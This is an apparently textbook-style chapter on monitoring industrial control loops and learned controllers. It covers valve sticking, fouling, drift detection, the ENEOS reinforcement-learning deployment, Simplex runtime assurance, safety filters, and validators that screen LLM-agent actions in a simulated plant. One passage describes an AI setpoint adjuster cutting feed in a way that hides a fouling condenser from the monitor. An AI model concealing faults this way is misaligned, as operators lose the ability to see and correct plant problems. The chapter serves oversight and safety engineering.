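The most direct check compares a valve's commanded position with its reported position. OperAItor's simulator represents the two separately for every valve, and several of its faults are mismatches between them. In one, the reactor's heating valve sticks fully open when it should be 61% open. A monitor can raise an alarm when the difference exceeds, say, 3 percentage points for longer than the valve takes to move. It must never treat a command as proof that the valve moved. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when a relief valve received the command to close, but the valve had stuck open. More than two hours passed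 before operators shut off the leak.

A valve's position sensor usually measures the position of the stem, so it misses a broken connection between the stem and the part that blocks the flow. The monitor can detect this fault by comparing the stem's position with the flow. If a valve has no position sensor, the monitor can use the flow instead, provided it allows for changes in pressure.

Sticking is the most common mechanical fault to look for. Friction holds the valve still while the command changes, until the force is large enough to make the valve jump. Suppose the column needs a cooling valve opening of 62%, but the valve moves only in jumps of 4 points and is now at 60%. The pressure rises slightly above its setpoint, and the controller's $I$ term keeps raising the command. When the command reaches 64%, the valve jumps to that position. Now the column has too much cooling, so the pressure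 falls below the setpoint and the command declines until the valve jumps back to 60%. The cycle keeps repeating because the valve can never rest at 62%.

During this cycle, the command rises and falls gradually while the position moves in steps, and a plot of position against command forms a loop instead of a line. If there is no position sensor, the monitor can measure the time between the pressure's crossings of its setpoint. Noise produces crossings at irregular intervals. Nearly equal intervals, such as 6.0, 6.2, 5.9 and 6.1 minutes, indicate an oscillation, in this case with a period of about 12 minutes.

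A control loop can oscillate because its valve sticks, its controller reacts too strongly, or a disturbance reaches it from another unit. One sticking valve can make a dozen loops oscillate with the same period, and repairing or retuning the other eleven would not stop the oscillation. The usual test is to hold a loop's valve still for a few cycles. If the oscillation stops, its source is in that loop; otherwise it is elsewhere. The test changes how the plant runs, so an autonomous plant should do it only within limits that engineers have approved.

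A loop can also deteriorate without oscillating. The Harris index, which the Canadian engineer Thomas Harris proposed in 1989, compares the smallest variance that any controller could achieve with the actual one:

$$\eta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{best}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}}$$

The best achievable variance is not zero, because a valve movement takes time to affect the measurement and no controller can remove a disturbance before then. Suppose a new random disturbance reaches the column's pressure every minute, a fraction $\varphi$ of the deviation remains one minute later, and a valve movement first affects the pressure after two minutes. In units of the disturbance's own variance, the unavoidable part comes from the first two minutes and is $1+\varphi^2$. The actual variance includes all the later minutes as well and adds up to $1/(1-\varphi^2)$. The index is therefore:

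$$\eta = (1+\varphi^2)(1-\varphi^2) = 1-\varphi^4$$

If 80% of a deviation remains after a minute, the index is 0.59. If the loop becomes sluggish and 95% remains, the index falls to 0.19. With disturbances of 0.002 bar, the standard deviation of the pressure rises only from 0.0033 to 0.0064 bar. That rise would not trigger any pressure alarm, but the index falls by two-thirds. Software estimates $\varphi$, or a more detailed version of it, from routine data, which requires knowing the delay but no special test of the plant.

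An index near 1 is not always desirable, because a controller that achieves the smallest possible variance may move its valve violently. Some loops should have a low index, such as those controlling the level in a drum, which engineers often let vary to keep the outflow smooth. A fall in a loop's index from its own past values is therefore a better warning than a low value. The index also doesn't show whether the cause is the valve, the tuning or a change in the disturbances.

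### Faults that good control hides

A loop can score well on the Harris index while equipment is failing, because the index measures only how well the loop holds its setpoint. When a controller compensates for a fouling condenser, the fault shows up in the controller's output rather than in the pressure, which is why Vyas and Mercangöz included controller outputs in their PCA monitor.

The valve opening also needs careful interpretation because it doesn't rise in proportion to fouling. In the condenser equation, the opening needed at full load is 60% divided by the condenser's effectiveness. If fouling removes one percentage point of effectiveness each week, the opening needed increases by a larger amount each week.

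| Week | Effectiveness | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 67% |
| 20 | 80% | 75% |
| 30 | 70% | 86% |
| 40 | 60% | 100% |

The fouling is steady, but the valve opens faster and faster. An engineer who extended the first ten weeks in a straight line would expect the valve to be fully open in week 60, but it is fully open in week 40. Dividing 60% by the current opening gives the effectiveness, which falls in a straight line, so extending that line gives the right date. OperAItor's monitor also estimates the time to a limit by extending recent trends in a straight line, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the result is only a short-term indicator.

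Monitoring the relations between variables gives an earlier warning than monitoring the valve alone. If steam flow is normal, $Q$ in the two-variable PCA model from the start of this section exceeds its threshold in week 7, when the valve reaches about 65%. A limit on the valve alone, set at three standard deviations (72%), would not be exceeded until week 17. Both warnings leave time to plan a cleaning, but an early warning matters more when a fault develops in hours.

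Warmer cooling water, as well as fouling, can open the valve. In the earlier test, a 3 K rise in water temperature had the same effect on the valve as a 13% loss of condenser effectiveness. The monitor needs the water temperature as an input, or hot afternoons will look like fouling. If engineers refit the model each month to the latest data, its baseline gradually comes to include the fouling and the alarm disappears. They should keep the original model, or at least a record of the clean condenser's performance, as a fixed reference.

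An AI that adjusts setpoints can hide a fault more thoroughly than a single controller. Suppose the cooling valve is fully open and the AI responds by reducing the feed by 15%. The condenser then has less vapour to handle, the valve returns to about 85% open, and the pressure stays at its setpoint. The clearest remaining sign is the lower production, which looks like an ordinary operating decision. The monitor therefore has to record the AI's setpoint changes along with the controller outputs, and compare the valve opening with the opening a clean condenser would need at the current feed. At 85% of full feed, a clean condenser would need the valve 51% open, so an opening of 85% shows that the condenser has lost 40% of its effectiveness.

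## Monitoring a learned controller for drift and unfamiliar conditions

A learned controller can go wrong even when every instrument, valve and condenser works properly. It can act in conditions its training never covered, its model can drift from the plant's actual behavior, and it can optimize a measured target that no longer matches the plant's purpose.

The first failure is hard to notice because a learned controller is a formula that gives an answer for any readings. The fouling condenser, for example, needs a valve opening of 60% divided by its effectiveness. As effectiveness falls from 100% to 80%, the required opening rises from 60% to 75%, and a straight line fits this range to within a percentage point. If a controller learned this line and effectiveness then fell to 60%, it would open the valve to 90% instead of the required 100%, and the command itself would look no different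 from a correct one.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources on machine learning in general, defines two forms of drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, as when the column's feed becomes richer in isopropanol. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, as when a fouled condenser removes less heat at the same valve opening. A check on the inputs can detect the richer feed but may miss the fouling, because each reading can still resemble the training data.

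The third failure is Goodhart's law again, this time through a faulty estimate. Suppose the controller must keep the distillate at 93% acetone or better with as little steam as possible, and a soft sensor estimates the purity (all numbers invented):

| Steam (t/h) | Estimated purity | True purity |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| 9.7 | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| 9.4 | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The soft sensor is accurate at two of the three settings, but the controller settles on 9.4 tonnes, where the estimate is wrong and the product is off specification. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed measures like this one from flawed training environments, such as a simulator whose valves move instantly. That simulator could teach a controller rapid movements that would wear out a real valve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of success separately from the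 training reward. For the column, these would include laboratory analyses of the distillate.

### How ENEOS Materials gave its controller authority

The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant shows how a company can extend a learned controller's authority in steps. The details come from ENEOS Materials, its supplier Yokogawa, and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

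ENEOS looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work, because it did not want to replace ordinary controllers that already worked well. It found a purification tower where operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

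| Stage | Who set the two valves | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator training | Nobody, since only the simulated plant was involved | Whether the controller learned a useful rule |
| Engineering review | Operators, as before | Its response to past data, including past problems; whether engineers could explain its actions |
| Advisory mode, six months | Operators, who entered the recommendations they accepted | Stability, product quality and the approval of experienced operators |
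| Closed loop, 35 days | The controller | Whether it could run continuously |
| Routine use, more than four years | The controller | Performance through seasons, feed changes and maintenance |

The team sent the controller back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, so the engineering review could have stopped the project. The field-test project took a year and a half, from August 2020 to February 2022. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant gives one to two years as typical.

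At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months in advisory mode would give operators about 17,500 occasions to compare the controller's settings with their own. This test is limited because it covers the controller and the operators together. If operators reject a setting, nobody learns how the plant would have responded to it, and if they correct a small error, the controller isn't tested on the conditions that error would have caused. Plant staff should therefore record every rejected recommendation and the reason, and treat the first weeks of closed-loop control as a new test.

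In that test, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, the controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Rule-based limits constrained its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. The team had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, according to Yokogawa (2022). The rule-based limits matter because training alone cannot block an action. The consultant explains that training penalizes the controller for leaving set bounds, which only makes such actions less likely.

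The operators had a stop control but apparently no clear rule for using it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, though it turned out to be right.

The companies report that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), this compares only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The announcement doesn't give tonnages or the baseline period. A large saving is plausible, since the controller could use waste heat that operators left unused, but 40% is the companies' own figure. The evidence for durability is better. The controller held the level within about 5% of its target, coped with a seasonal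 temperature range of about 40°C, and stayed in routine production for more than four years. How much this record shows about rare failures is a separate statistical question.

### Distance from the training data

The most direct monitor measures how far the current inputs lie from the data on which engineers trained the controller. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the $T^2$ calculation of the PCA monitor with every component retained. With $x$ for the current inputs, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the training data:

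$$d^2=(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

For two inputs scaled to $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correlation $r$, this becomes:

$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2r\,z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-r^2}$$

Suppose the column's controller uses the temperatures of the cooling water and the outside air. In training, the water averaged 20°C with a standard deviation of 4, the air averaged 15°C with a standard deviation of 8, and their correlation was 0.8. When the water is at 26°C and the air is at 27°C, both inputs are 1.5 standard deviations above average and $d^2$ is 2.5. If the water is at 26°C but the air is at 3°C, each temperature is still only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, but $d^2$ is 22.5. If the two inputs follow a bell curve, 99.73% of training data would give a value below 11.8. The training data had no relevant examples of warm water on a cold day, which might mean that a cooling-tower fan has failed.

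Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini used a chart of this kind in *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) and set its limit at the 99.73rd percentile of the recorded data. When the chart shows a new operating condition, their method trains an additional model for it. They tested the method on a simulated energy system.

The distance can miss problems. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), which used it to screen a model's forecasts of nuclear accidents, notes that the calculation assumes a single, roughly elliptical cloud of training data. If engineers trained the column's controller only at 60% and 100% of full throughput, the average would be 80%, and a column running at 80% would score close to zero although training never included it. Calculating a separate distance to each cluster and taking the smallest fixes this.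 The nuclear study also warns that averaging over time can dilute a short excursion, and that a wrong forecast can stay close to the training data. So a small distance does not show that the controller is right, though a large one is a reason for concern. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) similarly found that the distance was better at identifying a stuck or failing robot than at predicting which controller would do best.

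Engineers can test the monitor by withholding part of the known operating range from training. In *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers trained a network on gas turbine data up to 380 MW and kept the records from 381 to 395 MW to test it beyond that range. A plant could similarly withhold its hottest month and see whether the monitor flags it. The range also depends on the source of the training data. Yokogawa's current procedure, outlined in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), builds its simulator from two years of process history, so any feed the plant did not process in that time will be missing from the simulator.

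### Disagreement among models and conformal prediction

Another way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The models should agree in conditions where training data were plentiful. For example, five models might output cooling-valve openings of 60%, 61%, 61%, 62% and 62%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If their outputs in a new condition are 48%, 59%, 66%, 75% and 82%, the standard deviation is 13 points, and the average of 66% deserves little trust.

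Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because five models trained in one simulator all inherit its errors, just as three transmitters of the same make can share a fault. The models must also cover the same conditions, since a summer model and a winter model will normally disagree. Boca de Giuli and colleagues combine models that specialise in different conditions and give more weight to those trained on similar data. Their simulated system is the closest process example, but it therefore does not test disagreement as an alarm.

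Conformal prediction gives a model's forecast an error limit without assuming a bell curve. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, applies it to industrial control charts. Suppose a model forecasts the distillate's purity, and engineers have 99 laboratory results from stable operation that they did not use in training. They calculate the size of the forecast error for each result and sort the errors. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and $n$ errors, the limit is the error at this rank:

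$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

With an $\alpha$ of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 earlier errors. If that margin is 0.6 percentage points, a forecast of 94.8% gets a range from 94.2% to 95.4%, and a laboratory result of 93.9% falls outside it. If only one of the 99 earlier errors was at least as large, the new result has a conformal p-value of about 0.01, which an operator can read as "about one in a hundred normal results looks this odd". Making false alarms rarer requires more data. To match a traditional chart, Burger suggests an $\alpha$ of 0.27%, which requires at least 370 results.

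The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Burger treats this as a formal version of a stable process. A real column breaks the assumption because its successive readings are not independent. *EMForecaster* (2025), a study of wireless networks, warns that such dependence can void the guarantee. *SPACE* (2026) assumes exchangeability only since the most recent change of regime, which is more realistic, but the monitor must collect new data after each change before its limits are meaningful.

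Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms and does not ensure that any particular fault will be detected. It also holds only on average across all conditions. If a column runs steadily 90% of the time and the range contains 99% of the results during that time, it could contain only 59% of the results during upsets and still reach 95% overall. Burger proposes ranges that widen when local conditions are noisy or unfamiliar, so that a sudden widening warns of trouble before the product changes. This is promising, but the width comes from another learned estimate, which can also be wrong in new conditions. His published comparisons use simulated data.

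### Prediction error over time

Concept drift shows most clearly in a growing forecast error. A single error is mostly noise, so monitors add up small ones. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this with one line of arithmetic:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-0.5)$$

Here $e_t$ is the forecast error in standard deviations, and the monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds 5. In normal operation, subtracting 0.5 at each step keeps the sum close to zero. If fouling shifts the average error to 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 at each step and passes 5 after roughly 11 steps. Checking each error separately against a limit of three standard deviations would take 44 steps on average to detect the same shift. A second sum covers errors in the other direction.

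The time this takes depends on how soon the true value arrives. A forecast of the column's pressure one minute ahead can be checked a minute later, so 11 steps take 11 minutes. If a purity forecast has to be checked against laboratory results that arrive every four hours, the same 11 steps would take nearly two days. Naveed and colleagues point out that many machine learning systems never receive the true outcome while running. This is less of a problem in process plants, where instruments measure most of the important quantities.

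*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of industrial models, describes late detection as the main weakness of these tests, because the error may grow only after conditions have changed. The distance monitor can respond earlier, so a plant should run both. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns people and AI controllers working together, criticizes drift tests in general because a rising error does not show where the change happened. A biased transmitter produces the same rising error as an outdated model, so a plant should check its instruments and valves first.

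### The controller's own actions

The monitor should also record the size of the controller's valve movements, how often it reverses them, and how long its commands stay at a limit. An increase in reversals from 4 to 20 an hour needs an explanation even if the pressure is steady. Engineers should compare these measurements with the controller's own record from a period they have accepted. Manual operation is a poor baseline because the valve movements that alarmed the operators at Yokkaichi also improved control.

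*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this for model predictive control. The method summarises each period of operation in a set of features, such as average cost, settling time, margin to the limits and size of the disturbances, and calculates the period's Mahalanobis distance from periods of acceptable performance. The features include disturbances because a cost that is poor on a mild day may be good on a freezing one. Combining the features also catches periods in which each feature looks acceptable but the combination does not. The paper tests the method in a detailed simulation of a district heating system, which is fairly close to a process plant.

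A more immediate check is to compare the AI's commands with those of the fallback controller. The fallback calculates its own commands from the same readings but sends them only to the monitor. If the column's pressure is 0.02 bar above its setpoint, the proportional part of the fallback's rule would add 9 points of cooling. If the AI is closing the cooling valve at that moment, it is either anticipating something or making a mistake.

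The AI's commands and the fallback's will normally differ, since an AI that always matched the fallback would be useless. The monitor should look for changes in the usual difference, and especially for commands in opposite directions near an operating limit. It also has to keep the fallback's $I$ term matched to the real valve position. Otherwise the term keeps accumulating an error that the fallback cannot correct, and the comparison soon becomes meaningless. Conventional control had never managed the two valves at Yokkaichi well, so the natural comparison there would be with what experienced operators do.

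### Why drift is harder to detect in a closed loop

Most drift tests assume that the model does not affect the data it receives, but a controller's actions change the plant and therefore its later readings. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses the consequences.

Data from a controlled plant can misrepresent cause and effect. Suppose disturbances push the column's pressure up and down, and the controller (leaving aside its $I$ term) opens the cooling valve to 69% at 1.02 bar and closes it to 51% at 0.98 bar. In the records, a more open valve always goes with a higher pressure. A model fitted to these data would predict that each extra percentage point of opening raises the pressure by 0.0022 bar, although opening the valve actually lowers it. The model has captured the inverse of the controller's rule rather than the condenser's behaviour.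 A drift monitor that refits such a model every week could report a change in the plant when only the controller's tuning has changed.

Putting the AI in charge moves the plant to conditions that were rare under manual operation. Alarm limits based on months of manual data may therefore produce false alarms from the first day. Engineers then have to collect a new baseline under the AI's control, and any fault already present becomes part of it.

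Good control also makes drift harder to detect, because a steady plant provides little information. For example, if opening the valve by one point normally lowers the pressure by 0.001 bar within a minute and fouling halves this effect, the forecast for a one-point move is wrong by 0.0005 bar, which is lost in ordinary noise of 0.002 bar. For a ten-point move, the error is 0.005 bar, which is easy to see. The drift may therefore stay hidden until an upset forces a large move, when an accurate model matters most. Engineers can schedule small, approved setpoint changes and compare the response with earlier ones. These changes make the plant slightly less stable, but they separate the effect of the valve from that of disturbances.

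Lippi's remedy is to let the network continue learning slowly while an ordinary controller keeps the system stable. He tested this on a simulated oscillator that stands in for an exoskeleton joint, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on a column. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes similar fine-tuning for a simulated chemical reactor, because a controller trained on an imperfect model will be suboptimal on the real process. Both are right about the mismatch, but continuous learning leaves no fixed version to approve. Mallick and colleagues offer a better compromise for a hazardous plant. They leave the controller unchanged until its performance leaves the accepted range, so there are few new versions to approve.

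### When to investigate and when to switch back

An unfamiliar condition may be harmless, and switching controllers disturbs the plant. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a missed alarm may let a hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alarms. A sensible policy is to switch immediately if the learned controller could push the plant to a limit before somebody finds the cause, and to investigate first otherwise.

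| Monitor | Investigate | Return to the fallback controller |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | One exceedance, or a slow rise over weeks | Several exceedances in a row |
| Disagreement among models | A wider spread than usual | Proposals that move the valve in opposite directions |
| Forecast error | A CUSUM alarm with the plant steady | A CUSUM alarm while a margin to an operating limit is shrinking |
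| Action pattern | More reversals or larger moves than in the accepted record | Commands stuck at a limit while the deviation grows |
| Difference from fallback | A lasting change in the usual difference | Opposite commands near an operating limit |
| Laboratory result | One result clearly below the estimate | A confirmed result below specification |

The plant should also return to the fallback when two unrelated signals occur together, even if either alone would only call for an investigation. Engineers can set the exact numbers by replaying old records, as with the PCA monitor. These monitors evaluate the controller over minutes or weeks, so a validator must still check each action before it takes effect.

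The fallback must not be vulnerable to the same unfamiliar conditions as the AI. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses the distance to switch a particle accelerator from a learned controller to a simpler method that needs no model, so conditions missing from the training data do not affect that method the way they affect the learned controller. The column's ordinary pressure controller has the same advantage. But if the condenser has lost so much capacity that a fully open valve is not enough, no controller can hold the pressure, and the plant has to reduce its feed.

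Switching from the AI to the ordinary controller should not move the valve. Under the ordinary controller's rule, $u=b+K_pe+I$, this depends on the starting value of $I$. If the AI has the valve at 72%, the normal value $b$ is 60%, and the pressure is 0.01 bar high, the proportional term contributes 4.5 points, so $I$ must start at 7.5. If it started at zero, the valve would drop to 64.5% and the pressure would rise during the recovery. Switching back to the AI should require a person's approval and a period of familiar readings. Otherwise, a plant on the edge of the training range could switch back and forth repeatedly.

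### Retraining and the evidence it resets

Retraining can correct for drift, but it produces a different controller. The new version may do better on the new feed but worse in a condition that the old version handled well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The old version's hours of safe operation are therefore weak evidence that the new one is safe.

The ENEOS record shows how easily a model's version history gets lost. According to Yokogawa's account of the project, the refined version of the model took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yet its 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, or "the same model" may mean the same design. Either way, at least two versions ran during the four years of operation, and the companies have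 not published how long each ran.

The retrained version should therefore go through the stages again, though some can be shorter. Engineers can replay past upsets through both versions and examine every case where the commands differ. The new version can then run in advisory mode while the old one stays in control, before it gets a closed-loop trial. The plant should keep the old version ready, as the staff at Yokkaichi plan to do while they develop their next model. Frequent retraining makes these stages impossible to complete, because a controller that changes every month can never finish a 35-day trial.

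Seasonal changes call for a different solution. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested recurring drift in image data to see whether a system would retrain each time an old condition returned. Keeping a summer model and a winter model, as Boca de Giuli and colleagues' method allows, avoids that retraining and preserves some of the evidence that each model works. It does not preserve all of it if the plant blends the models' outputs, because adding a third model can change the blend in conditions where the first two had already been shown to work.

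Engineers also have to recalculate the monitors' limits before the new version takes control, because the existing limits are based on the old version's training data, forecast errors and usual behavior. The fixed references, such as the clean condenser's performance, should stay as they are.

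## Checking the AI's decisions before they reach the plant

Because drift monitors are too slow to stop a single bad command, engineers also check each command before it takes effect. The general approach, called runtime assurance, lets a capable but unproven controller act only while a simpler monitor can still switch to a fallback controller in time.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as a software architecture for process-control systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive, and nobody has to guarantee its behaviour. A high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, though performance may be lower. A decision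 module checks the state of the system and the proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller when an action is unsafe. On the example column, the AI would be the high-performance controller, the ordinary pressure controller would be the high-assurance controller, and a short program between them would be the decision module.

Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Waiting until the pressure crosses a limit is too late, because the pressure keeps rising for a while after the fallback takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system within all its limits indefinitely. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

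Suppose the column must stay below 1.20 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.03 bar a minute, and the fallback needs one minute to stop a rise (the last two numbers are invented). The column is then recoverable up to 1.17 bar. A decision module that checks every minute must switch to the fallback at 1.14 bar. If it checks only every five minutes, it must switch at 1.02 bar, which leaves the AI almost no room above the normal 1.00 bar.

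The recoverable set also shrinks as equipment wears. If a fouled condenser needs two minutes to stop a pressure rise, the switching point falls from 1.14 to 1.11 bar. A decision module that still switched at 1.14 bar could let the pressure reach 1.23 bar. The switching point should therefore depend on the latest estimate of the condenser's effectiveness.

Someone also has to show that the fallback works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. In the first, engineers heavily verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic so that they can certify a controller that nobody can verify directly. This is practical for preventing an aircraft from hitting the ground, because the fallback can be a single preset roll and pull-up. The second approach makes no assumptions about the fallback.

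In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach and prove that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. The AI's next command goes through only if the fallback could follow it with a complete sequence of commands that keeps the system safe. Otherwise the system carries out the last sequence that passed the check. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The method would suit a column whose fallback is model predictive control, which works well in practice but is hard to verify in advance. The safety argument then depends on the model used for the check.

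Both approaches fail if the checking program stops. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system could crash either of them. The decision module should therefore run on a different computer from the AI. The ordinary controllers should also accept an AI command only if it has a recent approval attached, so that they reject the AI's commands if the decision module crashes.

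### Shields and safety filters

A Simplex switch replaces the AI entirely, which is a drastic response to one bad command. A shield removes only the unsafe actions and lets the AI choose from the rest. To build the shield, engineers use a simplified model of the plant, with a limited number of states, to work out in advance which actions would leave no way to stay safe.

Suppose a tank must never hold more than 6 units of liquid, one unit arrives every minute, and the outlet pump takes two minutes to start. If the AI waits another minute when the tank holds 4 units, the level will rise to 5, which is allowed, but it will then reach 7 before the pump can run. The shield therefore removes the option of waiting once the tank holds 4 units.

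A safety filter handles continuous quantities. It changes a command by the smallest amount that makes the command acceptable. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. For a filter that keeps the column below 1.20 bar, which lies between the operating limit and the trip, $h$ is the remaining margin. The filter requires:

$$h = 1.20 - p, \qquad h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h$$

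The factor $\gamma$ is the share of the margin that the AI may use in one step. With a $\gamma$ of 0.2 and one-minute steps, the AI may use 20% of the margin each minute. At 1.10 bar the margin is 0.10 bar, so the pressure may rise by 0.02 bar in the next minute. If the AI tries to raise the feed by 10 kmol/h and the model predicts that this will add 0.05 bar, each kmol/h adds 0.005 bar. The filter therefore cuts the increase to 4 kmol/h.

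If the AI uses its full allowance every minute, the pressure rises to 1.12, 1.136 and then 1.149 bar, and reaches 1.189 bar after ten minutes. Each rise is smaller than the last, so the pressure approaches 1.20 bar without reaching it. The water-tank rule in *ModelPlex* is the special case where $\gamma$ is 1 and the controller may use the whole margin in one step. A smaller $\gamma$ leaves more time to correct a mistake but makes the AI slower.

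All of this assumes that the prediction is right. The table shows three cases in which the AI uses its full allowance.

| Case | Pressure after 1 minute | Pressure after 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is right | 1.120 bar | 1.136 bar |
| Feed has twice the predicted effect | 1.140 bar | 1.164 bar |
| A failing condenser adds another 0.05 bar a minute | 1.170 bar | 1.226 bar |

The filter handles the second case well because it measures the pressure again every minute and allows a smaller feed increase after each unexpectedly large rise. The pressure would cross the limit only if the feed had more than five times the predicted effect. In the third case the rise doesn't depend on the feed, so smaller feed increases cannot stop it. A filter that included the failing condenser in its prediction would require the change in feed to lower the pressure by 0.03 bar in the first minute,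 so it would cut the feed by 6 kmol/h even though the AI had requested an increase. If no available command satisfies the condition, the fallback has to take over.

Delays are more dangerous. If a change in feed takes five minutes to affect the pressure, a filter that predicts only one minute ahead forecasts no effect, so it approves five requests of 10 kmol/h before the first one changes the pressure. Together they add 0.25 bar and raise the pressure from 1.10 bar to the trip at 1.35. The prediction must therefore extend beyond the slowest effect that matters. Errors in the pressure reading also shift the limit that the filter enforces. If the transmitter reads 0.05 bar low, a filter meant to keep the pressure below 1.20 bar keeps it below 1.25 instead.

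### Validators for AI agents

A filter can cut a proposed feed increase from 10 kmol/h to 4, but it can't scale down an on/off action such as starting a standby pump. AI agents propose many on/off actions, often several at once, so a validator accepts or rejects their proposals. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two types of validator.

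A symbolic validator checks a proposal against a description of the plant, for example whether the named pump exists and whether the plant may enter the requested state. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same input, but it does not model how the process will respond. If fouling has forced a reactor's cooling valve fully open, a lower temperature setpoint can pass the symbolic checks even though the reactor cannot reach it. A simulation-based validator catches this by applying the action to a digital twin, a running model of the plant, and calculating the effects. This takes much longer, so the agent has time for fewer attempts.

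After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and tries again. Vyas and colleagues recommend stating which limit the proposal would breach, by how much and on which actuator, because agents correct themselves faster with these details than with a bare refusal. If the agent uses up its permitted attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. In the earlier design described in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), control could also pass to a human operator.

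Retries don't always help. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on a simulated mixing unit with faults such as a leak or a failing pump. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs without a retry, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51. GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but when the main pump had degraded, it often started that pump as well as the correct ones. Retries fixed only 44% of the runs that needed correction for this fault. Average run times were 33 and 41 seconds, which is fast enough for a slow batch process.

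### What validation changed in OperAItor

OperAItor has the most detailed comparison of validators on a process plant. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios on their simulated reactor and column. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. The agents could change setpoints and production rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, but they could not alter or bypass a trip.

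In one configuration, the system accepted any command that the plant's interface could carry out. In another, the same language model was called a second time to assess the proposed command. The digital twin simulated the next 30 minutes and searched for an action that would restore normal operation, or at least give a better result than doing nothing.

The fixed admissibility checks test whether the agent has filed a complete record of the action, cited real evidence from the plant, named the hazard, followed the procedure, and stayed within its authority. The agent's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. These checks use no simulation or language model, but the fifth configuration adds a 30-minute simulation to them.

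| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The numbers are plant stops out of 20. The agents' actions account for nearly all of the drop from 18 stops, because the first three models had 7 stops without validation and 5 to 8 with it. A validator could change little, because most of the remaining stops came from seven hard scenarios in which the condenser lost its cooling or the reflux drum leaked. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

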